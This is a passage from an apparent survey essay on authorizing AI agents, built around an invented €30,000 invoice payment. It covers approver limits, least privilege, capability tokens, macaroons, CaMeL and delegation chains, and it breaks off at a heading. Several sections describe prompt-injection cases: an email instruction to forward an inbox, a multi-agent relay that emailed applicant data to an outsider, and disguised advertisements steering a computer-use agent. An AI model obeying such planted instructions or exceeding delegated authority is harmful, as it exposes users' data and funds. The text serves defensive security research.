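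Blycha and colleagues also discuss the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, under which someone with delegated authority may not pass it on without the consent of the person who gave it. They discuss it in relation to AI agents that create further agents, though they note that it doesn't strictly govern these, since an AI agent is not an agent in law. The maxim protects the delegating person's choice of whose judgment to rely on, and that reason is relevant to the approval button too. The company chose directors to judge payments above €10,000, and the button replaces their judgment with the manager's.

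A payment can pass the approver-limit check even if the manager had no legal authority to approve it, because the access list may be out of date or wrong.

### Objections and replies

The company may have set the agent's €50,000 limit because it trusts the agent to pay the right firms the right sums, without deciding who may tell it to pay. If so, the limit can't be used to defend the €30,000 payment as already authorized. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its account of delegated permissions, where an administrator who grants an app broad access makes a judgment "about the application, not about the user".

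But the objection succeeds if the company has explicitly given managers the power to approve larger payments, because someone entitled to make that decision has made it. The argument for the approver limit then no longer applies, but a strict reading of the limit would still block the payment because the manager can't release €30,000 by hand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions each party may grant to others, and a company could treat the right to approve larger payments similarly. So the approver limit works better as a default than as an absolute rule. An explicit grant can reasonably override it, but a high limit on a service account shouldn't.

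Approval may also be only a review. If a director asked for the payment and the manager is just checking it against the invoice, the authority is the director's and the manager's limit seems irrelevant. This objection has some force when the director specified the payee and the sum. Often, though, the director will have said something like "settle the printing firm's account", and the model will have worked out the €30,000. The manager is then the first person to see the actual payment, and the director has not really decided on it. When the analyst is the requester, the objection fails because there is no director whose authority the payment could rest on.

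Reviewers who lack the permission for an action can still help by denying it. TYPO3 lets approvers deny a write that they could not have approved, since a denial executes nothing. But it refuses their approval even if the person who started the run has the necessary permission. Its developers reason that an approval step is "a queue, not a gate" if any approver can satisfy it for any tool.

The rule is harder to apply in an emergency, such as when the payment has to go out tonight and every director is on a plane. For irreversible actions, the UT Austin slides recommend either two-person approval or a "break-glass" procedure, which is emergency access with stronger identity checks, logging and a review afterwards. If the company has given managers such access in advance, and they can use it with or without the agent, the payment satisfies the approver limit. The slides also warn against treating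 an operator's absence as implied permission.

When the preferred approver doesn't answer in time, *xChk* widens the pool of approvers, and AWS suggests going to secondary reviewers or management, or else falling back on a safe default, which is usually to block the action. Asking more people is compatible with the approver limit only if the new approvers have the permission themselves. If the action is blocked instead, a company that adopts the limit without an emergency procedure will sometimes miss a payment it badly needed to make.

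Some agents run with no person present. Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request that has no user behind it, which is safe but rules out overnight work. GitLab makes an exception for scheduled automations, which have their own service account and are limited only by its role. Microsoft allows application permissions for autonomous agents but blocks some of the most powerful ones, including User.ReadWrite.All, even if an administrator consents. The approver limit doesn't forbid these arrangements, because it covers only approved actions. But it would be easy to evade if another program could give the approval. TYPO3 doesn't let a program approve writes, because a service account has no personal permissions to check.

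Finally, the approver's own permissions may be far too wide. An administrator who can do almost anything by hand can also approve almost anything, so any tighter limit has to come from restrictions on the agent. GitLab, for example, notes that when a user can open every project in a group, the agent's access depends on which projects its own account belongs to. The rule also doesn't prevent people from making poor decisions within their own permissions, as participants did in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*.

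## Least privilege: limiting the agent to what its task needs

The usual principle for restricting the agent itself is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle matters even when nobody is attacking the system.

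The same article sets out complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object. Without it, a program could get around a narrow grant through an unchecked route. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change in the meantime. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives an example in which a system authorizes and queues a trading agent's order, and the agent's trading limit then falls. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will submit it anyway.

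### Five levels of restriction

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the task needs a particular call, which values the call contains, what data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. The table gives an example of each from the invented company.

| Level | What the printing firm's invoice requires | What a careless deployer might allow |
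|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Reading invoices and releasing payments | Editing the payroll as well |
| This call | No payment if the analyst only asked whether the invoice was correct | A payment at any time |
| Values in the call | €30,000 to the printing firm's account | Up to €50,000 to any account |
| Data returned | The firm's bank details | Its whole supplier record, including staff phone numbers |
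| Sub-agent | Reading this invoice and its purchase order | Everything the main agent can do |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several common frameworks for building agents, found that they control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorize each call. With these defaults, a company could hide the payroll tool from an agent and still let it send any payment through the payment tool.

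Some research systems work at the narrower levels. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites tool calls to remove personal data that the task doesn't need, although its 90 test scenarios simulated model behaviour instead of using live models. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that requests a specific grant for each sub-agent. Each grant must stay within a limit for the whole task, which the system sets before the agent reads any files or tool output that might contain planted instructions.

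Permissions can also outlast the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. If the payment agent keeps its access after paying the printing firm, every later call may pass the authorization check even though the original task requires none of them.

### How much access programs have but don't need

Microsoft reports that its investigations found apps on its identity platform fully used only 10% of their permissions. It gives no date or method for this figure, which covers ordinary apps, not AI agents. Some of the excess permissions are never used, such as file access for a calendar app that never opens a file. The rest could be replaced with narrower ones, as when an app that only reads files also has permission to change them.

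*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, had excess privileges. Microsoft's similar figure measures something different, the share of permissions that apps fully use.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Dropbox. Six of them requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although the product presented the connector as read-only.

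### Systems that narrow permissions at run time

A deployer can't list every action an agent will need, so several recent systems derive permissions from the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a policy between the agent and its tools. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent works in four steps:

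1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy.
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and a call that matches no rule fails.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose a revised policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other revision needs approval.

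In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. One task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the policy has to expand. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction causes the language model to propose a rule that lets the agent send email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

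MiniScope doesn't let a language model decide which permissions a task needs. It uses the scopes of OAuth, a common standard through which users let one program use another service on their behalf. First, it works out from the service's documentation which operations each scope allows, and ranks one scope below another if its operations are a subset of the other's. The agent then submits a plan of tool calls, and MiniScope chooses the scopes that minimise

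Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations that scope allows. The selected scopes must cover every planned call. The user can grant any missing scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent, checks every call and attaches the credentials only to permitted ones.

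This calculation is hard because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, GPT 5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more operations than MiniScope's, depending on the type of request. For requests involving several applications, Qwen 3's choices allowed more than twice as many operations as MiniScope's.

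But the smallest grant depends on what one counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their best solution is unique. Counting operations also ignores differences in the data. Google has separate read-only scopes for a user's own calendar events and public events, but MiniScope treats them as equivalent because they allow the same operations.

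*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that authorizes exact operations, such as one transfer of $100 to Bob, instead of transfers in general. The user submits a task, and each service uses a language model to work out which call to expect. Suppose the user wants to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase expects a payment to Citi equal to a quarter of the balance, and Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but not $101. PAuth prompts the user about any call that doesn't match.

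| System | Test set | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks with planted instructions | AgentDojo: 1.0%, down from 39.9%; ASB: 3.9%, down from 70.3% | Success rate similar to that without Progent | 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval |
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time; confirmation rate of 18–60% in simulated Gmail use |
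| PAuth | 100 ordinary tasks and 634 altered calls, built on AgentDojo | None of the 634 | All 100 authorized | Each service needs a language model to translate the task |

These results are not directly comparable. Progent's tests used attacks on a working agent, while PAuth's tested whether services would reject calls with the wrong values, the wrong tool or a skipped condition. PAuth's perfect score also depends on the assumption that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully before submitting it.

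Progent's main results don't depend on careful approvers, because Shi and colleagues configured it to accept every expansion, simulating a user who always says yes. The initial policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. However, the agent in these tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so Progent stops fewer additional attacks when the model is already better defended. They give no figures for added time or computation.

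*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) mainly restricts tools that can change something outside the agent. Before deployment, the system builds a verified inventory of tools and labels the ones that can make such changes as high-risk. While the agent runs, it can use all the low-risk tools but gets access to a high-risk tool only when a step needs it. A language model then judges the call to that tool against a short summary of the task so far.

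On 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 629 versions with attacks, AgenTRIM had a lower attack rate than the benchmark's own defences and a higher task success rate than the unprotected agent. Betser and colleagues also report that Progent clearly reduces task success, which conflicts with Shi and colleagues' account. Betser and colleagues took the figures for rival systems from those systems' papers instead of running the systems again, so their comparison doesn't settle the disagreement.

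AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, restricts the servers that provide tools to agents. According to Surapani and colleagues' summary, the paper found that these servers often run with broad access to the host computer. AgentBound uses a declarative policy that states what each server may access. This limits the damage a faulty or malicious tool can do, even when the agent had a good reason to call it.

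### Why a least-privileged agent can still amplify an approver

Least privilege limits an agent's permissions to those its task needs. For instance, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that agents have the minimum permissions "required to complete their defined tasks". The approver limit instead restricts an agent's actions to those the person approving them has permission to take.

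Under least privilege, an agent's permissions should match the set of actions its task needs as closely as possible. That set doesn't depend on who approves the actions. Suppose a company's agent has to pay invoices of up to €50,000. A €50,000 limit is no higher than the task requires, but a manager with a lower limit can still approve a payment that they aren't permitted to make themselves.

Narrowing the agent's permissions for each task doesn't solve this. If Progent's policy began with a €10,000 limit, raising it to €30,000 would count as an expansion and might go to the manager for approval. Progent would compare the new policy with the old one, but not with what the manager is allowed to approve. The company could add a permanent rule against payments above €10,000, but that would also block directors unless the company wrote separate rules for different approvers.

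PAuth has the same gap if nothing else checks the person's permissions. A clear request for a €30,000 payment doesn't show that the person making it may release that amount. Sharma and colleagues point out the converse, that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. They treat such limits as access control, a separate layer that can run alongside PAuth.

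MiniScope does better here because it sends calls with the user's own credentials, not because it applies least privilege. When the user is also the approver, using those credentials would prevent amplification even if MiniScope had given the agent every available scope.

Shajari proposes another cap: an agent's authority can never exceed a ceiling declared by the principal who authorizes it. This is closer to the approver limit because the ceiling comes from a principal rather than the task. It would enforce the approver limit only if the approver declared the ceiling and couldn't set it above their own permissions. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker in one trading domain.

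### When acceptable permissions combine

Suppose an agent may add suppliers to the company's records and pay any registered supplier up to €10,000. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they let the agent pay anyone.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because of such combinations. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access or influence what other agents do with their permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) similarly found, in three scenarios, that risks compound when an agent's capabilities combine.

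This is a good objection to reviewing permissions one at a time, but it is weaker against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, which concerns the whole set of privileges that a job requires. A reviewer who looked at the whole set could notice that paying invoices doesn't require adding suppliers, and have another agent add them. But if the second agent can add a supplier that the first then pays, the same combination is still possible, and checking either agent's permissions alone won't reveal it. This is the difference between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro described, here across several agents.

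Parisel's framework offers a way to look for these combinations. It arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments, and measures how far apart two actions are:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

Here a and b are actions on different resources, D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in different parts of the finance department are about 0.055 apart. The distance is about 0.219 between finance and engineering, and 0.875 between the company's two main divisions.

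The framework then draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate. It keeps only links that span at least a distance chosen by the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
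- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No link creates a prohibited combination, such as an agent influencing the decision to grant its own access.

In one worked case, an agent that wants access to a release writes to a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to grant it. Both agents stay within the distance budget, and the company has allowed the link between them. The framework still flags the pair because the first agent can influence the decision about its own access. A review of each agent's permissions would probably miss this.

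Parisel gives an invented example but no test on real systems, so it is unclear how many of the flagged combinations would matter in practice. The framework could raise many false alarms because it assumes that any two agents that can communicate can influence each other. It also omits timing and conditional approvals, and its distance measure doesn't distinguish reading a file from deleting it. Parisel presents least autonomy as an addition to least privilege, not a replacement.

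Other controls are simpler. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines limits based on role and task with bans on certain combinations of permissions. Nine of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) controlled which data and tools their agents could use, and some developers restricted combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of inappropriate services.

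Checking combinations still doesn't enforce the approver limit. Parisel's framework records whose approval can grant which access, but it doesn't check whether the approver could have used that access directly. If a manager and a director could both approve the €30,000 payment, the framework would record the same power for each, even though only the director could release the money without the agent.

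## Capabilities: references that carry their own permission

A company could also enforce the manager's €10,000 limit without checking each approval against a list. To approve a payment, the manager would give the agent what computer scientists call a capability, rather than click a button that lets the runtime continue. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it in stated ways. A manager who lacked the capability for a payment could not approve it.

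*Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) credits the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn and defines it as an object name paired with a set of access rights. A name alone isn't a capability. Anyone can type "/etc/passwd", the name of a file on Unix computers, but typing it doesn't give them the right to open the file. When a program opens a file, Unix gives it a file descriptor, a number that points to an entry in a table the program can use but not edit. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

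### How capabilities differ from access-control lists

In a table of users and resources, each column is a resource's access-control list and each row is a user's list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues reject the common conclusion that the two are equivalent, because their references point in opposite directions. An access-control list is stored with the resource and refers to users, who need a separate way to name the resource. A capability is held by the user and refers to the resource, so it can both name the resource and carry permission to use it. The table also omits the rules for changing permissions, which differ between the two kinds of system.

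| | Access-control list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the permission sits | With the resource | With the holder |
| What a request contains | The target's name; the system then looks up the caller | A reference that names the target and carries the right to use it |
| Who can usually extend access | Anyone who may edit the resource's list | A holder, by passing on a reference |
| Who usually holds the permission | A user account | One running program |

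The last row matters for agents because capability systems can treat every running program separately. Whoever maintains an access-control list has to know which users exist, so in practice the lists name fairly stable accounts. If the payment agent ran ten times under one service account, all the runs would share its €50,000 limit. With capabilities, each run could hold a different set.

### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

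Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records because a user could give it the file's name and its own license allowed it to write there. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to its statistics file and to nothing else in the same directory. A user who wanted debugging output would have to pass the compiler a reference to a file they could write to. Someone without write access to the billing file would have no such reference to pass. They could still type the name "(SYSX)BILL", but the compiler could not use it to open the file.

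Miller and colleagues use a simplified version of the story in which the compiler needs to write to the billing file. It holds one key to that file for billing and receives another key from the user for debugging output. The compiler has as much access as before, but it can now select which permission to use for each purpose.

Keeping the compiler's permissions separate from the user's isn't enough if the compiler tries each one until a request succeeds, because it might use its own permission to open the billing file on the user's behalf. The safest design makes it impossible to name a file without also supplying the right to use it, so each request comes with the permission it needs. A badly written compiler could still send debugging output to the wrong reference.

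### What an approver can hand over

The strictest version of this idea is the object-capability model, in which programs and resources are all objects and can affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** It has the reference when the system starts. The deployer might start the payment agent with a reference to the invoice folder.
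- **Parenthood:** It creates a new object and receives the only reference to it, as when the agent creates a draft payment.
- **Endowment:** Its creator gives it some of the creator's own references. A main agent might create a sub-agent and give it a reference to one purchase order.
- **Introduction:** Another object that holds references to both parties sends one to the other. A manager who can reach both the agent and a payment function can send the agent a reference to that function.

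Suppose the agent starts without any reference that can release money, and the manager holds one that can release up to €10,000. To approve an €8,000 invoice, the manager creates a narrower reference that can pay the printing firm €8,000 once, and sends it to the agent. The manager has no reference that can pay the €30,000 invoice. Creating a new object wouldn't help, because the manager could give it only references the manager already had. A director could supply the missing reference, and the payment would then be made under the director's authority.

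The manager can therefore supply only what the manager holds, so no separate check of the approval against the manager's limit is needed. But this depends on how the company sets up the system. If the agent starts with a reference that can release €50,000, the manager's approval adds no permission and is again just a signal to continue.

The payment system must also refuse requests that rely on ambient authority. If the agent's account name is enough to get a payment approved, the agent doesn't need the manager's reference. References must also be unforgeable, which is hard to ensure with a language model because it can produce any text. The design in *Authority Is Not a String* avoids this problem by keeping capabilities in the runtime, so the model can propose actions but never holds the capabilities. Each capability combines a type of effect, such as writing a file, with a test on the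 details, such as whether the file is in a certain folder.

Finally, the tool must not use a credential that permits more than the reference it was given. Suppose the payment tool accepts the manager's €10,000 reference but then contacts the bank with an account that can release €50,000. The manager's limit then depends on the tool's code enforcing it, and a bug could release up to €50,000.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets similar conditions for agents that act by writing programs. Code must not be able to forge capabilities, and capabilities must control every effect that matters for safety, except those the system can contain while the program runs. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent writes in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. Before a program runs, the compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses and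 rejects the program if it breaks the rules.

TACIT kept secret files out of an agent's output in all 131 trials with each of two models. Without this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. Compared with normal tool calls, agents did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on simulated customer service, while the share of a set of coding problems that MiniMax M2.5 solved fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

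The guarantee weakens when the agent starts an external program, because the Scala compiler can't check what that program does. Protection then depends on the list of commands the agent may run. The payment tool with the €50,000 bank account has the same problem, since the references control access to the tool but not what the tool can do.

### Rights amplification

Some capability systems deliberately let a program use two references together to do something that neither allows alone. Researchers call this rights amplification, and usually illustrate it with a can of food and a can opener. In software, a programmer can create a matched pair of functions, a sealer and an unsealer. The sealer puts a reference in a box that only the matching unsealer can open. A bank program can use such a pair to recognise accounts it created and refuse imitations.

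If U(x) is the set of operations that reference x allows, rights amplification means that

U(x and y together) contains an operation that is in neither U(x) nor U(y).

Suppose the company gives the manager a sealed box containing the right to pay the €30,000 invoice, and gives the agent the unsealer. Neither can make the payment alone. The manager approves the payment by handing the agent the box. Although the manager held the box, the payment exceeds what the manager could do without the agent, so this is authority amplification.

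If the company wanted this arrangement, the box is an explicit grant that can reasonably override the approver limit. But the principle that people can hand over only what they hold doesn't enforce the approver limit by itself. The company also has to check what the manager's references allow without the agent's, and whether combining the two allows anything more.

### Macaroons

Most agents call services over a network, where a reference has to take the form of data. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can narrow by adding conditions, called caveats. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. If the service's secret key is k and the token's identifier is id, then

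s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are caveats. The holder receives the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code, s₂. To add another caveat, the holder computes HMAC(s₂, c₃) and replaces s₂ with the result. Removing c₂ would require s₁, which the holder doesn't have and can't work out from s₂. When the token comes back, the service recomputes the whole chain from k and checks that the request meets every caveat.

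If the payment service gave the manager a macaroon with the caveat "at most €10,000", the manager could add "only to the printing firm" and "at most €8,000" and pass the macaroon to the agent. The agent could narrow the permission further but not widen it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* builds its model of delegation on this limit, which applies to every holder of a capability.

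The result depends on which token the manager restricts, however. If the manager instead adds the caveat "€30,000 to the printing firm" to the agent's own €50,000 macaroon, the new token allows less than the agent's original but still exceeds the manager's €10,000 limit. A macaroon can also carry a caveat that another service, such as an approval system, must confirm. But if any manager's approval satisfies that caveat, this manager can still authorize a payment above €10,000.

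Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, criticises macaroons because any service that verifies one needs the secret key, and so could also forge one. Prakash also considers caveats too simple to express time limits, budgets and similar rules. But Surapani and colleagues list time limits and use limits among the caveats an agent could add for a sub-agent, as long as the verifier understands them. The forgery problem matters most when several organisations have to verify the same token, because a company that issues and checks its own tokens already trusts the service with the key.

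### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known agent design to use the word "capability". It protects agents from planted instructions. One language model turns the user's request into a program but never receives the data that the tools return. A second model processes that data, for example to summarise an email, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security rules before each tool call.

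*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it. CaMeL's interpreter can apply this rule because it attaches capabilities to each value. These capabilities are closer to labels than to Dennis and Van Horn's references, which let their holder act on an object. The labels help the interpreter decide where data may go.

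Researchers have also tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. Its original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 70 tools and 27 attacker goals across simulated settings such as an office and a Slack workspace. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Odersky and colleagues later tested TACIT on AgentDojo with the same two models used in CaMeL's evaluation. TACIT blocked all but one attack and completed a similar share of tasks.

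CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent asked one agent for job applicants' details and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The main agent's request to the sending agent included the summary, which contained a planted instruction. The sending agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of agents with an untrusted tool is vulnerable in this way on at least one request.

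The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. An interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instructions, and the data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. The evaluation used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
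| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this set of attacks may be too weak to test the newest models properly. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes a plan in advance with branches for foreseeable situations. The adapted design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add new steps to the plan, but they could steer the agent into an existing branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a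 cookie notice. CaMeL's security rules are of little help here, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

None of this checks whether the user has enough authority. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the manager asks for a €30,000 payment, the planning model will include it in the plan. A security rule could block the payment only if someone had written the manager's €10,000 limit into the rule.

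### Tokens that limit each agent call

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is closer to the older idea of a capability, because its tokens, which Prakash calls invocation-bound capability tokens, carry permission to act. In the version for several agents, each token is a chain of signed blocks that agents can extend but not rewrite. The person or system that starts the task signs the root block, which sets the permitted tools, the budget, the expiry time and how many times agents may pass the token on. Each agent that passes the token on adds a block naming the recipient and the purpose, and can narrow the permissions but not widen them. The agent that does the work may add a final block recording the result and the cost.

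In Prakash's example, a person's system issues a token that allows search and email, has a budget of $5 and expires after 30 minutes. The main agent narrows the token to search with a budget of $1 and passes it to a research agent. The search service checks the signatures, the narrowing and the expiry time before it responds. If the research agent tried to send an email with this token, the email service would refuse.

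AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which repeated six types of attack 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six types but missed attempts to pass the token on too many times or without stating a purpose. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they all ran on one machine, and Prakash hasn't deployed AIP with real users. The budget is also only a ceiling for each token, so another program has to add up what the agent spends.

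Approvals depend most on who signs the root block and what they may put in it. AIP checks that later blocks stay within the root block, but the checks Prakash describes don't include whether the root block's signer could have performed the action personally. If the manager's system signs a root block for €30,000, every later step can be valid even though the manager is allowed to release only €10,000. AIP would enforce the approver limit if the approver signed the root block and the payment system refused any block that exceeded the signer's own permissions.

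*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new token for each action the model proposes. A policy engine, ordinary software outside the model, checks seven conditions, including whether the stated purpose is allowed, whether important details such as a payee come from a trusted source, and whether the agent has recently behaved suspiciously. A gateway checks the token again before passing the call to the tool. With GPT-5.4, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or a second benchmark, but Suresh and Gao ran each test only once.

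None of the seven conditions concerns a human approver's permissions. The deployer's policy sets the limits, so if that policy allows the agent to release €30,000, AgentCap can issue a valid token for the payment regardless of who clicked "approve".

### Taking capabilities back

Miller and colleagues argue that the person who grants a capability can later cut off access, though they accept the common objection that nobody can take the capability itself back from its holder. The manager gives the agent a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on to the payment function, rather than a direct reference to the function, and keeps control of the forwarder. If the invoice turns out to be fake, the manager switches the forwarder off, and the agent's reference stops working. This also cuts off any sub-agent that received the reference from the agent.

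Redell described this method in 1974, but later researchers still claimed that capabilities couldn't support revocation. Miller and Shapiro explain that these researchers considered only changes to who holds which reference. Switching off the forwarder changes what the forwarder does, which removes the agent's authority even though the agent still holds the same references.

Not everyone found these replies convincing. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. In 2015, Jerry Leichter wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. This criticism is weak for revocation, because a forwarder is an ordinary object that uses ordinary references. Revoking access with a forwarder does require that the holder have no other route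 to the payment function.

Agent tokens often rely on expiry instead. AIP's tokens normally last less than an hour, and its first version has no working way to revoke them earlier. That lifetime may be acceptable for a search but is long for a payment. AgentCap's gateway checks for revocation before each call. *Lingering Authority* (2026) goes further for coding agents, with a design that aims to withdraw temporary access as soon as the reason for it ends, even if nothing has gone wrong.

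### Sharing capabilities

In the object-capability model, Alice can send Bob a reference only if she already has a reference to Bob. This contradicts another claim critics make, that anyone who holds a capability can pass it to anyone else. A company can keep its payment agent from sharing a payment reference with an outside program by making sure no chain of references connects them.

Miller and colleagues trace the objection partly to a 1984 argument by Boebert, in which one program writes a capability into shared memory and another program, which has access to secret data, reads the capability and uses it to leak the data. The attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data, and most capability systems keep the two separate.

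Their reply is much weaker for agent tokens because these are data. An agent that can send an email can put a macaroon in it. Miller and colleagues compare signed certificates to keys that people can copy and give to anyone, and they accept that the objection holds for that model.

Designers can reduce the risk by tying a token to one agent, so that a stranger can't use a copy. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a service can ask an agent to prove that it is the intended holder, and AgentCap ties tokens to both an agent and a session. But the intended holder can still use its own token at a stranger's request, so tying tokens to agents doesn't prevent a confused deputy.

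### Capabilities that are too broad

A capability can also allow far more than the task requires. Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for an entire email service gives an agent too much authority. POSIX capabilities, a feature of Unix-like systems, can be just as broad, and one of them lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer. However, Miller and colleagues rightly say that these aren't capabilities in the full sense, because they come from a fixed list and can't refer to individual files.

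Making a capability narrow takes work, and designers can overlook an important limit. For example, a sample banking rule from Suresh and Gao allows one transfer within 30 seconds and checks that the payee comes from a trusted source, but it doesn't limit the amount.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources up to mid-2026 and found no agent framework that enforces the object-capability discipline end to end, from the person who starts a task to the service that carries it out. Because this was a structured narrative review, it could have missed one. They also found no work on combining the discipline with tasks that people describe in ordinary language. Odersky and colleagues' TACIT enforces much of the discipline within a single agent's code, but they leave a full test with several agents to future work. AgentCap, which appeared after the review, covers several agents, but its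 authority starts with the deployer's policy rather than a reference that the approver holds.

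## Delegation chains from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

Agents usually reach services through ordinary accounts and tokens instead of capabilities, so a payment system needs another way to determine who authorized a request. A delegation chain is a record of who passed authority to whom, from a person through one or more agents to the service that acts. For the printing firm's invoice, the chain might run from a director to the payment agent, then to a sub-agent that releases the money.

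### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, distinguishes two ways for one program to act for someone else. Under impersonation, an agent presents a person's identity as its own, so the service receives only the person's identity. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service receives both. According to the standard, impersonation can also have limits, such as a short lifetime or a single use.

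| | Impersonation of the manager | Delegation by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who the payment system sees | The manager | The manager and the agent |
| Limit on a payment | The manager's €10,000 | Depends on how the company combines the two limits |
| What the log shows | The manager paid | The agent paid on the manager's behalf |

Red Hat warns that anyone who takes over an agent impersonating a person gets all the access that person's token allows. If that agent calls other agents, they all appear in the log under one identity, so an investigator can't tell which agent did what.

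Impersonating the approver enforces the approver's limit. Delegation gives better records because it shows both parties, but the payment system can still apply the agent's €50,000 limit instead of the approver's.

### "Speaks for"

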